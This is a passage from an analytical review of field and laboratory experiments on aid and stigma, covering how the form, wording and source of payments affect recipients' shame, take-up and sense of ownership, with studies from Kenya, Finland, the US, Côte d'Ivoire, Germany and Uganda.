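People were as willing to accept government money as government food. Government money caused the least shame, but it also made them feel least cared for. The choice of arrangement might therefore depend on whether the payer cares more about sparing recipients shame or making them feel loved.

Kassirer and colleagues think that people feel they have already paid the government through taxes and jury service, so its money is a fair return, which would make it an earned return in the sense used here. The experiment can't rule out that people regard government money as theirs by right, whatever they have contributed. Participants may also have been thinking of the pandemic stimulus payments, which went to most American households, so receiving one was little indication of poverty.

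People also have more ordinary reasons to prefer food. Hirvonen and Hoddinott's *Beneficiary Views on Cash and In-Kind Payments* (2020) followed households in Ethiopia's national safety net programme, which makes most of its payments in cash. Most recipients said they would rather have some or all of their payment in food, and more said so when food prices were high. A fixed sum of cash buys less food when prices rise. In Kibera, people did not know the value of the aid until they came to collect it, so some of those offered cash may have stayed away because they expected only a few coins. Food aid was also more familiar there. In a pilot survey, 56% said it was more common than cash aid, and 13% said the opposite.

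The two Kenyan trials conflict less than they seem to. Shapiro compared cash with training, fertiliser and chicks, which, unlike a bag of flour, all imply how recipients should earn a living. Cash was also easier to accept in Shapiro's trial, because it arrived by phone while most programme recipients had to go somewhere. About 2% of those offered cash refused it, whereas about 8% of those offered a programme did not attend or collect it.

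### Courtesy without extra money

Payers can also change how they treat people without changing the aid. *A dignity framework for respectful development* covers three experiments on this, with aid recipients, charity staff and donors, and IDinsight gives details of what appear to be the same studies.

For the experiment with recipients, researchers sent text messages inviting 2,000 people in Kibera to a session at a research laboratory. Some got a standard message, some got one that used their name, and some got one that used their name and offered a choice of appointment time. In all, 239 people came, between 10.5% and 13% of each group. The researchers then measured how much money people gave away in a game, their confidence in their own abilities, and their wellbeing. Neither of the personalized messages made a significant difference to any of these.

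This is weak evidence that courtesy doesn't matter. With roughly 80 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is three times the advantage of cash on Shapiro's index. None of the reported outcomes measured whether people had felt respected.

The second study surveyed 407 people who worked for American non-profits. Just over half said they would take a pay cut to work somewhere more respectful, and 39% said they would insist on more respectful treatment even if their organisation then served fewer people. They thought their employers were most likely to promise to always address people by name, one of the courtesies that had no measurable effect in Kibera.

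The third, IDinsight's donation experiment, involved 660 Americans. Average hypothetical donations rose from $64 to $93 when respectful treatment meant serving 5% fewer people, and to $82 when it meant serving 10% fewer. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, which may explain the later paper's more pessimistic conclusion about donors.

### Trust in the state

Finland's basic income trial is the best-known test of whether unconditional money changes how people see the state. Kela, the country's social insurance institution, randomly chose 2,000 people aged 25 to 58 who were receiving its unemployment benefits in November 2016, according to its *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*. Each received €560 a month through 2017 and 2018 without having to claim it or meet any conditions. Everyone else on the same benefits formed the control group. The Nomad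 Today noted that participation was compulsory, so the recipients were not limited to people who liked the idea of a basic income.

Researchers asked people to rate their trust in others and in institutions from 0 to 10. Recipients reported more trust in other people than the control group did and, according to BIEN, more trust in politicians, political parties, the police and the courts. Kela paid both groups, so a change of payer cannot explain the difference.

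*All you need is trust! Results from the Finnish basic income experiment* (University of Bath, 2019) describes its survey results as indicative, not proof of cause, because the response rate was low. Random selection makes the comparison fair only if the people who responded were similar in both groups, and recipients who were pleased with the payment may have been more likely to respond. The breadth of the result is also a little suspicious, because it extends to the police and the courts, which had nothing to do with the payment. Recipients may have been in a better mood about everything.

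Minna Ylikännö of Kela suggested, in a statement from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, that the lack of conditions may have increased trust, but said the study could not establish with certainty why recipients were doing better. The trial, which aimed partly to reduce bureaucracy, removed the need to claim, the conditions and the means test together. A simple comparison of the two groups cannot show whether people trusted the state more because it asked less of them or because their income had become predictable.

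Evidence from elsewhere suggests that Finland is not a special case. In *Anti-poverty programs can change how people see the state and each other*, Kosec and Mo (2026) reviewed nearly 90 studies from six continents that tried to establish cause and effect. They found that social transfers influenced voting, trust in institutions, civic participation and feelings about neighbours. They also describe Woudou Oumar, a recipient in northern Cameroon who lost his home to a flood. He used a government-supported transfer to rebuild it, buy seed and pay for his daughters' schooling, and he became more hopeful.

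### Neighbours who get nothing

A payment can also change how others see its recipients, and trials that survey only recipients will miss this. In a pilot for the Kibera and US experiments, Kassirer and colleagues found that observers attached more of the stigma of poverty to recipients of money than to recipients of food. Shapiro's questions covered only what recipients felt, and Orkin and Ridley's review leaves out effects on how people behave towards one another.

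Resentment could also bias the trials' results. In Finland, the control group was made up of unemployed people who had not been drawn for a widely reported experiment. If some of them resented this, their trust in politicians may have fallen, and the gap between the groups would overstate the payment's effect on recipients' trust. The same could happen in any trial where the control group knows that others are getting money.

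How much neighbours mind may depend on what recipients do with the money. *Rethinking vulnerability and humanitarian assistance in the pastoral drylands* describes research in refugee camps in northern Uganda, where people often shared food aid with neighbours but shared cash with fewer people, mostly relatives and close friends. Respondents in northern Kenya and southern Ethiopia, however, said people shared cash widely, under the same rules as anything else they had. Where cash is shared widely, neighbours may get part of a payment made to someone else, and telling recipients that the money is theirs alone could contradict what the community believes.

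## Field experiments that changed only the words

Several research teams have kept a payment the same and changed only what they told people about it. They have done this with a small cash payment in Nairobi, unclaimed tax credits and stimulus cheques in the United States, and rent assistance in Austin and Denver.

### Three explanations for 400 shillings

Of the 30 largest cash transfer programmes in Africa, 97% have mission statements that stress what recipients lack, according to FinDev Blog's *Beyond "The Poor"* (2024). In a comment on the article, Wanja Muchangi, a Kenyan reader, remembered turning down donated shoes while living in a slum because the donors called them help for the poor. "We didn't think we qualified," Muchangi wrote.

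The psychologist Catherine Thomas had worked in Nairobi, where some charities presented the area as a strong and hopeful community and others as a charity case. In July 2017 Thomas and colleagues tested whether the difference mattered. They recruited 565 residents of Kibera and Kawangware, two of Kenya's largest informal settlements, and promised each 400 shillings, about two days' wages, from an organisation with no ties to the research centre that ran the survey. Abraham, a member of the team, recorded the procedure in a public registry (*More Than Money*, 2017).

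Survey software picked one of three messages at random for each person.

| Message | People who heard it | The organisation's aim | Examples of what the money could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty alleviation | 189 | Help the poor meet basic needs | Pay debts and rent, buy food and clothes |
| Individual empowerment | 174 | Help individuals pursue their own goals and become self-reliant | Start a business, train for a job, make art |
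| Community empowerment | 202 | Help people improve their own lives and the lives of those they care about | Create jobs for others, provide services, teach children |

People heard their message, received the money on their phones and heard the message again. The interviewer then asked questions that reinforced it. Those who had heard the poverty message talked about their needs, and the others talked about their goals. The experiment therefore varied a short conversation as well as the few sentences of the message.

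The researchers then measured people's confidence in their own abilities and the stigma they expected. To measure stigma, they asked, for example, whether others would see them as selfish and dependent or as lucky and responsible. The researchers then offered three choices. People picked two short videos to watch from a set of six, two that taught business skills and four that were entertainment, such as comedy and football highlights. They could send back 100 or 200 of their shillings and receive that amount plus 50% two weeks later. They could also stay on to record the organisation's message in their own voice for future recipients.

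Compared with the poverty message, both empowerment messages raised people's confidence in their abilities and their expectation of moving up in society. Only the community message significantly reduced stigma and led people to choose more of the skills videos. *The Meaning of Money Matters*, an early summary of the results by Thomas, Otis and colleagues, reported no significant differences in saving or in support for the organisation. The offer of 50% interest in two weeks may have been so attractive that the wording could add little to saving.

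The team aimed to recruit enough people to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations. With groups of this size, a difference has to reach roughly 0.2 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the community message's effects on stigma and on the videos were probably at least that large. That is more than the 0.13 advantage of cash over farm programmes on Shapiro's index of autonomy, dignity and trust. However, small experiments tend to overstate statistically significant effects, and people answered these questions minutes after hearing the message.

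Every group heard some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the poverty message harmed people or the community message helped them. On FinDev Blog, members of the team presented the results as evidence that talk of "the poor" disempowers recipients, but the results are equally consistent with a poverty message that has no effect and a community message that helps. A fourth group that received the money without any explanation would have shown which is right.

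All three messages also presented the money as a gift or as help for people in need. It was a one-time payment that an organisation had chosen to give. Nobody heard that they had a right to the 400 shillings, partly owned the fund it came from, or had earned it. The experiment therefore shows that the purpose of a gift can matter, but it did not test Ferguson's claim that a share is easier to accept than a gift.

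If anything, the result favours the view that self-respect comes from contributing, because in the community message the organisation gave people money so that they could do something for others. Mauss's theory is also consistent with this, since someone who cannot repay a foreign donor can still discharge the debt by passing on the benefit. The measure of stigma is less helpful here because it counted being seen as lucky as a good thing, though a gift implies luck in a way that a right does not.

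Thomas attributes the stronger effect of the community message to local culture. According to Stanford News' *'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'* (2020), people in these settlements live close together and depend on one another, so a message about individual success suits them less well. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a significant effect for one message and a non-significant effect for another do not prove that the two messages differ. However, the weak effect of the individual message does count against the idea that people simply followed the examples they had heard, since that message also mentioned starting a business, which should have made the business videos attractive.

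A field experiment in rural Niger, reported in the dissertation *Can psychologically and culturally wise narratives of aid better interrupt cycles* (Thomas, 2022), offers some support for the Nairobi result. Women watched a short video and took part in a guided discussion. When these stressed what women could achieve together with others, households were better off a year later, for instance in food security, than households that had no video or discussion. A version about individual independence again brought more limited benefits. This is the nearest thing to a replication, and the effect lasted much longer than in Nairobi. But a video and a discussion are more than a change of wording, and the comparison households received neither.

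A payer that cannot run an experiment in every country needs another way to choose its wording. Thomas and colleagues asked recipients in Nairobi to predict which message would best motivate people in their community to build skills. These predictions ranked the messages more accurately than people's own ratings of the messages or small pilot experiments did, which suggests that people may be better at judging what will motivate their neighbours than at explaining what motivated them.

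Charities might still avoid the community message if donors gave more in response to hardship. In an online survey, the researchers entered 1,400 Americans in a draw for $100, showed each person one of the three descriptions and asked how much of the prize they would donate if they won. Robson (2021), in *'You can improve the policy by attending to people's dignity'*, reports that people pledged about 37% on average, with little difference between the messages. This is better evidence than hypothetical donations because the pledge could cost people real money. However, every version also said that the recipients lived on less than $2 a day, so the charity had changed how it described its mission without hiding the poverty.

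### Money that "belongs to you"

The experiments that come closest to testing a sense of ownership were done in the United States, where the tax system pays low-paid workers an Earned Income Tax Credit. About 20% of eligible people do not claim it. De La Rosa, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Psychological ownership interventions increase interest in claiming government benefits* that applying feels like asking for help, which people dislike, and would feel less so if they thought of the money as already theirs. De La Rosa described this to Stanford's business school as "claiming what's yours".

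The researchers worked with Code for America, a non-profit whose website, GetCalFresh, helps people apply for food benefits. They sent emails or texts to people who had used the site and whose incomes suggested that they qualified for a tax credit. Half read that they "may be eligible" for a credit of a stated amount. The other half read that they had a credit of that amount "that belongs to you", and that it was easy to file "to get your money". A further experiment applied the same idea to the government's $1,200 pandemic stimulus cheque, among people who had reported no earnings and had probably not received it automatically.

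| Payment | Wording | Visited the website | Began a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit (9,828 people) | "may be eligible" | 15.5% | 5.1% |
| Tax credit | "belongs to you" | 29.9% | 11.5% |
| Stimulus cheque (41,096 people) | "are eligible" | 14.0% | 7.4% |
| Stimulus cheque | "belongs to you" | 17.5% | 8.9% |

All four differences between the wordings are statistically significant. Visitors who had read the ownership message were also about as likely as other visitors to begin a claim, or more likely. On the tax credit site, 38% of them began one, against 33% of the others. For the stimulus cheque, the rates were similar, at 51% and 53%.

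Because "may be eligible" sounds less certain than "belongs to you", the researchers repeated the tax credit experiment with 9,805 people and told the comparison group that they "are eligible". The ownership message still did better, by 36.7% to 20.7%. It also did better than a message about the approaching deadline (27.5%) and one that mentioned the millions of people who had already filed. That last message did worse (17.4%) than the plain one.

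The effect on the stimulus cheque was much smaller. De La Rosa and colleagues suspect that ownership wording works best when people are unsure whether something is theirs. Most American households received a stimulus cheque, so many people may already have seen it as theirs. If this explanation is right, telling people they own a fund would have the largest effect on payments they now see as charity, provided they believe the claim.

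The researchers tested their explanation on 810 people whose finances had suffered in the pandemic. One group read that organisations were "giving away" their COVID funds "to people in need". The other read that they might have COVID funds available to use "as your own money". Both groups could then ask for a list of funds. This comes closest to comparing a gift, or help for need, with an owner's share. In the ownership group, 68.1% asked for information and 20.5% clicked the link, compared with 53.6% and 12.6% in the other group. The ownership group also felt less discomfort about asking for help, averaging 4.15 on a nine-point scale compared with 4.83.

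De La Rosa and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the wording's effect on requests for information passed through discomfort. They multiplied how much the wording lowered discomfort by how much more likely people with less discomfort were to ask for information than others who had read the same words. The 95% confidence interval for the result ran from 0.017 to 0.116, which excludes zero, so the results fit the explanation that the wording worked partly by lowering discomfort.

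They do not prove it, because the researchers randomised the wording, not the discomfort, and asked about discomfort after people had made their choice. Someone who had just asked for the list might well say they had felt no hesitation.

The two texts differed in more than ownership, since only the comparison group read about "people in need". In an earlier pilot study of 507 people, each extra point on a nine-point scale of ownership was associated with 0.12 points less reluctance to ask for help. The ownership text about COVID funds raised feelings of ownership by 2.08 points, which at the pilot's rate would lower reluctance by about 0.25 points. Reluctance actually fell by 0.68 points, so part of the improvement could have come from not calling recipients needy. The comparison is loose, because the pilot concerned a tax credit and different people.

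Neither this text nor the messages about tax credits and cheques gave people a reason why the money was theirs. Paine's reason was that nobody made the earth, and Ferguson's was membership of the group. The people in these experiments only read the words "your" and "belongs to you". The results are in one way more impressive because so small a change had an effect, but they cannot show whether people would find a fuller argument for common ownership convincing.

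The ownership message worked without making the credit seem like pay. In De La Rosa and colleagues' *Supplementary Information* (2021), online participants who imagined receiving the message felt more strongly that the money was theirs (5.70 against 4.94 out of nine). In another online group, those who imagined receiving it felt less strongly that they had worked hard for the money (4.56 against 5.24), although a test with 140 people who had received food benefits found no such difference. This suggests that people can see a payment as their own without seeing it as earned, which a defender of shares needs to be true.

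### Stigma without a change in stigma

Surprisingly, the ownership message had no effect on stigma in the same supplementary study. Participants rated the stigma of getting the credit at 2.62 out of seven after the plain message and 2.61 after the ownership message, and those who received the ownership message were no less likely to expect others to treat them badly.

Both ratings are near the bottom of the scale, so there was little stigma to remove. The questions also covered only what other people think, not whether participants would feel ashamed of themselves, and discomfort at asking for help seems closer to that kind of shame than to a fear of gossip. The finding rules out the idea that "belongs to you" makes people expect more respect from others, but the wording may still have changed their self-respect.

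*It's Not Your Fault* (Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2022), a study of emergency rental assistance during the pandemic, also found evidence of this private kind of shame. Funding was unusually plentiful, but many cities and states struggled to get it to tenants. In a pilot survey of 493 low-income Americans, receiving rental assistance carried more stigma than receiving Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and about as much as having a mental illness.

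The researchers wrote outreach messages telling people that it was not their fault if they were struggling with the rent and that many residents might need extra help because of COVID-19. The messages also stressed that the programme was there for every eligible resident to get the help they deserved, and played down the selection process. The money was still presented as help for people in need rather than as an owner's share, but the new wording addressed van Oorschot's criterion of control by treating that need as nobody's fault.

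To see what the wording changed, the researchers showed a version of it to 622 low-income people online. Compared with a plain version, it reduced internalised stigma, meaning shame about oneself, by 0.30 points from an average of about 4.3 out of seven. The stigma that people expected from others fell by 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant. The share who said they were at least somewhat likely to apply was 75.0%, against 72.2% with the plain version, and this difference was not significant either. A difference of 2.8 points is about what one would expect, because 0.30 points is only about a fifth of a standard deviation of stigma, and Lasky-Fink and colleagues later found that willingness to apply fell by 9 to 19 points for each standard deviation increase.

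### From clicks to rent money in Austin and Denver

The city of Austin emailed 54,544 residents on its mailing list about rental assistance. Half received plain information and half received the destigmatising version. The share who clicked through to the application website was 2.0% with the plain email and 2.7% with the destigmatising one, a relative increase of 36%. The difference is highly statistically significant, but the researchers could not tell who went on to apply.

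The researchers could find out in Denver, where they sent postcards instead of emails. They divided 62,529 households that probably rented their homes into three groups and followed them for eight weeks.

| Group | Requested an application | Submitted an application |
|---|---|---|
| No postcard | 0.9% | 0.53% |
| Postcard with information | 1.4% | 0.66% |
| Postcard with information and destigmatising words | 1.6% | 0.73% |

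The request figures cover only the 25,229 households served by the largest of the three non-profits that ran the scheme, because the other two did not keep proper records.

Postcards with plain information raised requests significantly compared with no postcard, and more of these households eventually received money. The added effect of the destigmatising words is much less certain. They raised requests by a further 0.25 percentage points (*p* = 0.15), submitted applications by 0.07 points (*p* = 0.34), and the share of households that received money by 0.04 points (*p* = 0.49). Chance alone could easily produce differences like these. The People Lab's *Does reducing stigma increase the take-up of rental assistance?*, a summary by the Harvard group behind the study, says that the gains in requests and applications were not significant. The paper's abstract is less careful, and reports that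 the wording increased completed applications by about 11%, from 0.66% to 0.73%.

The direct comparison between the two postcards tests the effect of the wording, and it shows no clear difference in submitted applications. Households that received the destigmatising postcard submitted significantly more applications than households that received no postcard, while the plain postcard's effect fell short of significance. That contrast does not show that only the destigmatising wording worked, because each result compares a postcard with no postcard.

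The trial was too small to show whether the gap between the postcards was real. The researchers found a gap of 0.07 percentage points but could reliably detect only gaps of 0.2 points or more. Detecting the smaller gap would take about eight times as many households. If it is real, it amounts to 7 more applications for every 10,000 postcards, which may still be worthwhile because changing the words costs nothing.

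The results were more striking for Black residents, who submitted 5% of the applications from households without a postcard, 17% from those with the plain postcard and 26% from those with the destigmatising one. Lasky-Fink and Linos call this analysis exploratory. They knew the race of only about a third of applicants, which left a few dozen people in each group, and the overall pattern was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

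Earlier experiments had mixed results. Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the US tax authority, which sent letters to people who had not claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. According to Lasky-Fink and Linos, letters that addressed one possible source of stigma did not meaningfully increase take-up. Schanzenbach (2009) found that people were about 30% more likely to want to know more about food assistance when it was called "benefit transfer" instead of "food stamps", but that study measured interest rather than claims.

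The benefit itself may also explain the difference. The tax credit carries little stigma, as Bhargava and Manoli noted, and its name already implies that people earned it. But De La Rosa and colleagues nearly doubled visits for the same credit with ownership wording. Such wording might have an effect that reassurance about stigma does not, or both might raise clicks much more than they raise claims.

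### What a click says about dignity

The ownership experiments cannot settle that last point, because Code for America could track people only on its own website, and they filed their taxes through an outside company or with the help of volunteers. De La Rosa and colleagues know who began a claim but not who received money. Of these American experiments on wording, only Denver's followed people through to payment, and the effect of the wording there was too small to distinguish from zero.

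People who click because a message says money belongs to them may also be disappointed. Code for America estimated eligibility from income and household size, so some people told "you have a tax credit" presumably had none. They could reasonably feel cheated, whereas rejected applicants who had asked for help might not mind much.

Take-up is an incomplete measure of dignity even when the records are good. In the earlier example based on Moffitt's model, stigma reduced the value of a $1,000 benefit to $464 for a person who claimed it anyway. Wording that cut this person's stigma cost from 0.05 to 0.03 would raise that value to $675 without changing the take-up figures. Applicants in Denver may therefore have felt less stigma despite the weak results there, and the lower internalised stigma in the online test gives some reason to think they did.

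Researchers have measured that gain only briefly, and mostly in people who imagined the payment. In Nairobi people had real money on their phones, but they answered the questions in the same session. The American field experiments included no questions about respect or shame. Jennifer Sheehy-Skeffington, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, told Robson that an empowering message needs reinforcement at every stage, from the forms people sign to the attitudes of staff. If a tenant reads that the problem is not their fault and then meets a suspicious official, the official's attitude may leave the stronger impression.

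Wording may also influence how people use money. *Bonus or Rebate?* (Epley, Mak and Idson, 2006) found that people were more likely to spend money when researchers called it a bonus than when they called it a rebate. A rebate sounds like getting one's own money back, while a bonus sounds like a gain. This supports the idea that people treat their own money differently from a windfall, but whether people spend or save a payment doesn't show whether they were embarrassed to receive it.

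Friendlier messages can also be harder to believe. Online participants thought the ownership message seemed more like spam than the plain one (7.42 against 6.71 out of nine), and those who thought so were less confident of getting the money. Lasky-Fink and Linos found that people rated their destigmatising postcard as slightly less credible than the plain version. In the field, more people still responded to the ownership message. But in Homa Bay, GiveDirectly attributed the refusals partly to disbelief that a stranger would give away so much money. The ownership message might work better if it came from an institution that people already trusted to hold the money.

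## Experiments that changed who pays

The payer may matter as well as the wording. In the American experiment by Kassirer and colleagues, participants felt less shame about money from the government than about money from a charity, but the payment was imaginary. Economists in Abidjan and Berlin have changed the payer using real money. In Indonesia, Uganda and Ghana, political scientists have changed the apparent source of a public budget and measured how severely people judged those who spent it.

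### Asking for money in Abidjan

*Social Observability and Demand for Transfers* (Fafchamps and Sadou Zouleya, 2026) reports an experiment with 392 adults, mostly from poor neighbourhoods of Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire. They took part in 36 sessions of about 11 people each in August and September 2024. Every participant privately chose a pseudonym and used it throughout the session, and only six said they knew anyone else in the room. Small teams then competed in a quiz or physical games, because people tend to care more about the opinion of a group they feel part of.

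Participants then received an income, set by lottery in half the sessions and by a game in the others. In the game, players had to find how far they could inflate a series of balloons before each one burst. Earnings averaged 5,809 CFA francs, or about $9.30, on top of 5,000 francs for travel. Participants could then apply for a transfer of 3,000 francs, about five hours' wages, reserved for the three lowest earners in the session. They knew their own earnings but not their rank. Applying took a single answer, so paperwork could not deter anyone.

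In the private sessions, applications were confidential. In the public ones, applicants raised their hands, and the researchers wrote each applicant's pseudonym and earnings on a board before announcing who qualified.

The researchers also varied who paid. In half the sessions they funded the transfer themselves. In the other half they first invited everyone to give part of their earnings to the low earners, without mentioning that people could later apply for the money. More than 80% gave something.

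| Who funded the transfer | What set people's earnings | Applied in private | Applied in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | Lottery | 91% | 58% |
| The researchers | Balloon game | 87% | 65% |
| Other participants | Lottery | 84% | 66% |
| Other participants | Balloon game | 84% | 38% |

Having to apply in public cut applications by 31 percentage points on average. The drop appears in every row, and controlling for age, sex and education barely changes it.

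The effect of the payer is less certain. Funding from other participants cut applications by an estimated 10 points more, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of about 3. The estimated fall is statistically significant only when Fafchamps and Sadou Zouleya control for how much each person had earned, which raises it to 11 points.

Most of that fall comes from the last row. After a lottery, slightly more people asked in public for other participants' money than for the researchers' money, though chance could easily explain the difference. After the balloon game, 65% asked when the researchers paid and 38% asked when other participants paid. Effort alone did not deter people either, because when the researchers paid, publicity put off fewer people after the game than after the lottery. Participants seem to have been most reluctant when a claim would reveal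 a poor score to the people whose money they were asking for.

This pattern needs a second study. Fafchamps and Sadou Zouleya did not publish an analysis plan in advance, and they added two sessions to the combination in the last row, with public applications, to measure it more precisely. Readers therefore cannot check whether the researchers always expected that combination to matter most. Its result comes from six sessions, so one or two unusually shy groups could have changed it a lot.

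The two payers did not offer quite the same amount. Successful applicants shared the donations, and the researchers guaranteed them at least 3,000 francs each. If 11 people each gave a fifth of average earnings, three recipients would get about 4,300 francs each. People were therefore turning down at least as much money as the researchers offered, which makes their reluctance more striking.

Making applications public reduced the application rate by 36 percentage points among people who did not qualify and by 28 points among people who did. This gives some support to Charles Murray's idea that stigma screens out people who do not need the money. But publicity also led more than a quarter of the low earners who qualified to go without the money, although all of them had applied when applications were private.

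Strangers who know each other only by pseudonyms can do each other little harm, yet publicity had more effect on people who scored higher on a questionnaire about taking other people's perspectives. Fafchamps and Sadou Zouleya conclude that the deterrent is partly psychological.

### Living off others in Berlin

Claiming support publicly can reveal that a person did badly and that they are willing to live off others. Friedrichsen, König and Schmacker (2017), in *Welfare Stigma in the Lab*, separated these two signals in an experiment with 441 people, nearly all students, at the Technical University of Berlin.

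Participants answered 18 general knowledge questions and were ranked in groups of three. The top person received €16, the second €11 and the third €6. The third could claim another €3. In some sessions the other two paid for this, losing €2 and €1, and in the rest the researchers paid. The ranks followed the quiz scores in some sessions and were random in others.

Before learning their rank, participants decided whether they would claim if they came third. They made this decision twice, once for a private claim on the computer and once for a public claim, which meant walking through the room to collect a slip of paper from the experimenter's desk.

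| Who paid the €3 | What set the ranks | Claimed in private | Claimed in public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other participants | Quiz | 87.9% | 57.6% | 30.3 |
| Other participants | Chance | 86.2% | 67.3% | 18.9 |
| The researchers | Quiz | 94.2% | 76.8% | 17.4 |
| The researchers | Chance | 91.7% | 89.6% | 2.1 |

When the researchers paid and chance set the ranks, publicity made no detectable difference to take-up, so walking through the room was not embarrassing in itself. Basing the ranks on the quiz widened the gap between private and public take-up by about 15 points, and taking the money from other participants widened it by about 17. In a later version of the paper, *Social Image Concerns and Welfare Take-Up*, Friedrichsen, König and Schmacker (2018) call these effects ability stigma and free-rider stigma. They resemble, respectively, the inference and the resentment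 in Besley and Coate's models.

The payer mattered much less when claims were private. In private, people were about six percentage points less likely to claim other participants' money than the researchers' money, a difference that could be due to chance. In public, they were about 20 points less likely. Still, 87% claimed other participants' money in private, far more than would have if taking it had troubled their consciences. Changing the payer seems to have affected the stigma people expected from others more than their self-respect. This fits the evidence in *Stigma in Welfare Programs* that stigma falls when a claim is harder to observe.

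When the money came from researchers and went to people who had simply been unlucky, publicity cut claims by 33 points in Abidjan and by 2 in Berlin. One possible reason is that a claim in Berlin took effect only for the person who came third, so nobody could be caught asking for money meant for somebody poorer. Applicants in Abidjan ran that risk, and Fafchamps and Sadou Zouleya accept that they cannot separate its effect from the embarrassment of asking. The participants also differed greatly, and German students may see €3 from a university as part of the game.

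Friedrichsen and colleagues also had participants vote, after learning their ranks, on whether claims should be public or private. The computer picked one vote in each group to decide. Publicity would have saved money for the people in first and second place, who would pay for the claims, because it discouraged claiming. More than half of them still voted for privacy, and 82% of those who voted against publicity agreed that they did not want the claimant to be ashamed. Murray expects taxpayers to tolerate generous support because claiming is unpleasant, but most of the payers in this experiment voted to make it less unpleasant.

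### Do people guard tax money more closely?

The source of the money might affect the payer's legitimacy as well as claimants' embarrassment. People may judge a payer more strictly if they think the money was theirs to begin with. Political scientists have studied this for government budgets rather than for income support. Many believe governments that rely on oil or foreign aid face less pressure to spend well, because the money did not come from citizens.

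One reason to expect this is that people mind losing a dollar they have held more than missing out on one they never had. Another is that they seem to treat earned money as more their own. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren found that people who had earned their money in the laboratory gave much less of it to a stranger than people who had been handed it. The evidence from Abidjan is weaker. Participants there donated about 21% of lottery winnings and 16% of earnings from the balloon game, a difference that chance could explain.

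Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, tested the idea in Blora, a district in Central Java that depends on central government transfers and also has income from oil and gas. The experiment involved 1,863 randomly chosen residents and was part of a public awareness campaign in the months before the 2010 election for district head. Canvassers asked some residents to pay a simulated tax to the district and drew their attention to the share of its budget that came from taxes. The others paid nothing and heard about the share of the same budget that came from windfalls.

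The tax made a modest difference. Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, an earlier version of the study, reports that people in the tax group were five points more willing to monitor the budget and six points more likely to use a postcard campaign to tell the district head that they were dissatisfied. They were no more likely to take part in politics overall. Paler attributes the difference to their belief that taxes made up more of the budget, which strengthened their feeling that it belonged to them.

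Some participants in both groups also received information about how the district spent its money. This raised the share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed by 44 percentage points, and the effect was about the same in the windfall and tax groups. Paying no tax seems to have made people less inclined to check on the government, but they objected just as much to misused money once they saw the figures. A fund that pays dividends out of oil or company profits might therefore escape scrutiny until a scandal, and then face as much anger as a tax authority would.

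### A personal share of the oil

In *Owning It*, de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would guard oil money as closely as taxes if they thought of it as theirs. They ran a game in Kampala about an imaginary budget. One player, the Leader, received a fund of 10 units and decided how much to keep and how much to pass to another, the Citizen. The Citizen set a minimum in advance. If the Leader passed on less, the Citizen paid one unit to make the Leader lose four. The two players met only once, so punishing the Leader could not bring the Citizen any money later.

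In the tax version, the Citizen earned 10 units and paid five in tax, which the researchers doubled to create the fund. In the windfall versions, the Citizen earned five units and the fund came from oil, aid or an unspecified grant. In every version, therefore, the Citizen had five units and the fund held 10. Citizens set a minimum 0.42 units higher when the money came from their taxes. Average minimums in these games ranged from 4.3 to 5.4 units.

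The researchers then left out the tax and changed what they told people about the oil. Some Citizens heard that half of the fund was the share of the oil money "that belongs to you, as the citizen". They never held this money, but the minimum they demanded was 0.44 units higher than that of other Citizens playing for oil money, about the same increase as paying a tax produced. A similar statement about foreign aid raised the minimum by 0.40 units. Citizens who heard that oil money was meant to belong to all Ugandans and to benefit citizens like them demanded almost the same amount as those who heard only that the money came from oil.

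This distinction matters for payments framed as an owner's share. Politicians often say that a country's resources belong to the people, but here that statement had an effect only when it named a personal share.

Citizens who heard that five units were theirs may instead have taken five as the fair amount and punished Leaders who gave less, without feeling any more like owners. Reported ownership did not rise significantly in the oil experiment, although it was measured on a crude four-point scale. In the aid experiment, which used an 11-point scale, reported ownership did rise, and it accounted for about half of the effect on the minimum. A version that named a personal share without giving its size would help to settle this.

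### From the game to real budgets

De la Cuesta and colleagues also tried to make people feel that they owned real public money, in a national survey of 2,514 Ugandans. Interviewers told some respondents how much aid or oil revenue the government had received over ten years and how much their household would have received if everybody had got an equal share. Those respondents then planned how they would have spent it, much like imagining an Alaskan dividend.

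Among household heads, on whom the researchers focused, the exercise raised the sense of owning the money by about 0.3 standard deviations. But it did not significantly increase actions such as texting for information on government spending, sending a message to a national official, or choosing an anti-corruption charity over a health charity for a small donation. The combined effect on these actions was 0.04 standard deviations for aid and 0.02 for oil.

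The averages may hide opposite reactions. People who had doubted that they could influence the government took about 0.2 standard deviations more action after the exercise, while those who had been more confident took slightly less. Neither change was significant at the 5% level. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest that learning about huge budgets may dishearten people, which could cancel out the effect of ownership. President Yoweri Museveni has called Uganda's reserves "my oil", and Ugandans who believe him may see little point in acting as owners.

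The advantage of taxes is also uncertain outside the laboratory. In Martin's earlier games in Uganda, taxation raised people's willingness to punish leaders by 12%, and by 30% among those with the most experience of paying tax. But in *Taxation without Representation*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues ran identical experiments on large representative samples in Ghana and Uganda. About half of the participants signed petitions and donated money to scrutinise the budget, and they were no more likely to do so when the revenue came from taxes than when it came from oil or aid.

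The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), offers two explanations. People in developing countries pay much of their tax through the price of goods, where they may not notice it. Many already feel strongly that all public revenue is theirs, so reminding them that they have paid would add little.

### When only the payer changes

Who paid mattered most to claimants when someone in the room would visibly be paying. Berlin students readily took one another's money in private but hesitated to do so in public. Participants in Abidjan hesitated most when their own poor performance was also visible. If this holds outside the laboratory, funding benefits from an oil or investment fund instead of taxes would help most when people have to claim in front of others, and would do little when the payment arrives unseen in a bank account. However,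 taxpayers are millions of strangers who are usually not in the room, and neither experiment tested whether claimants see them as more like the other participants or more like the researchers.

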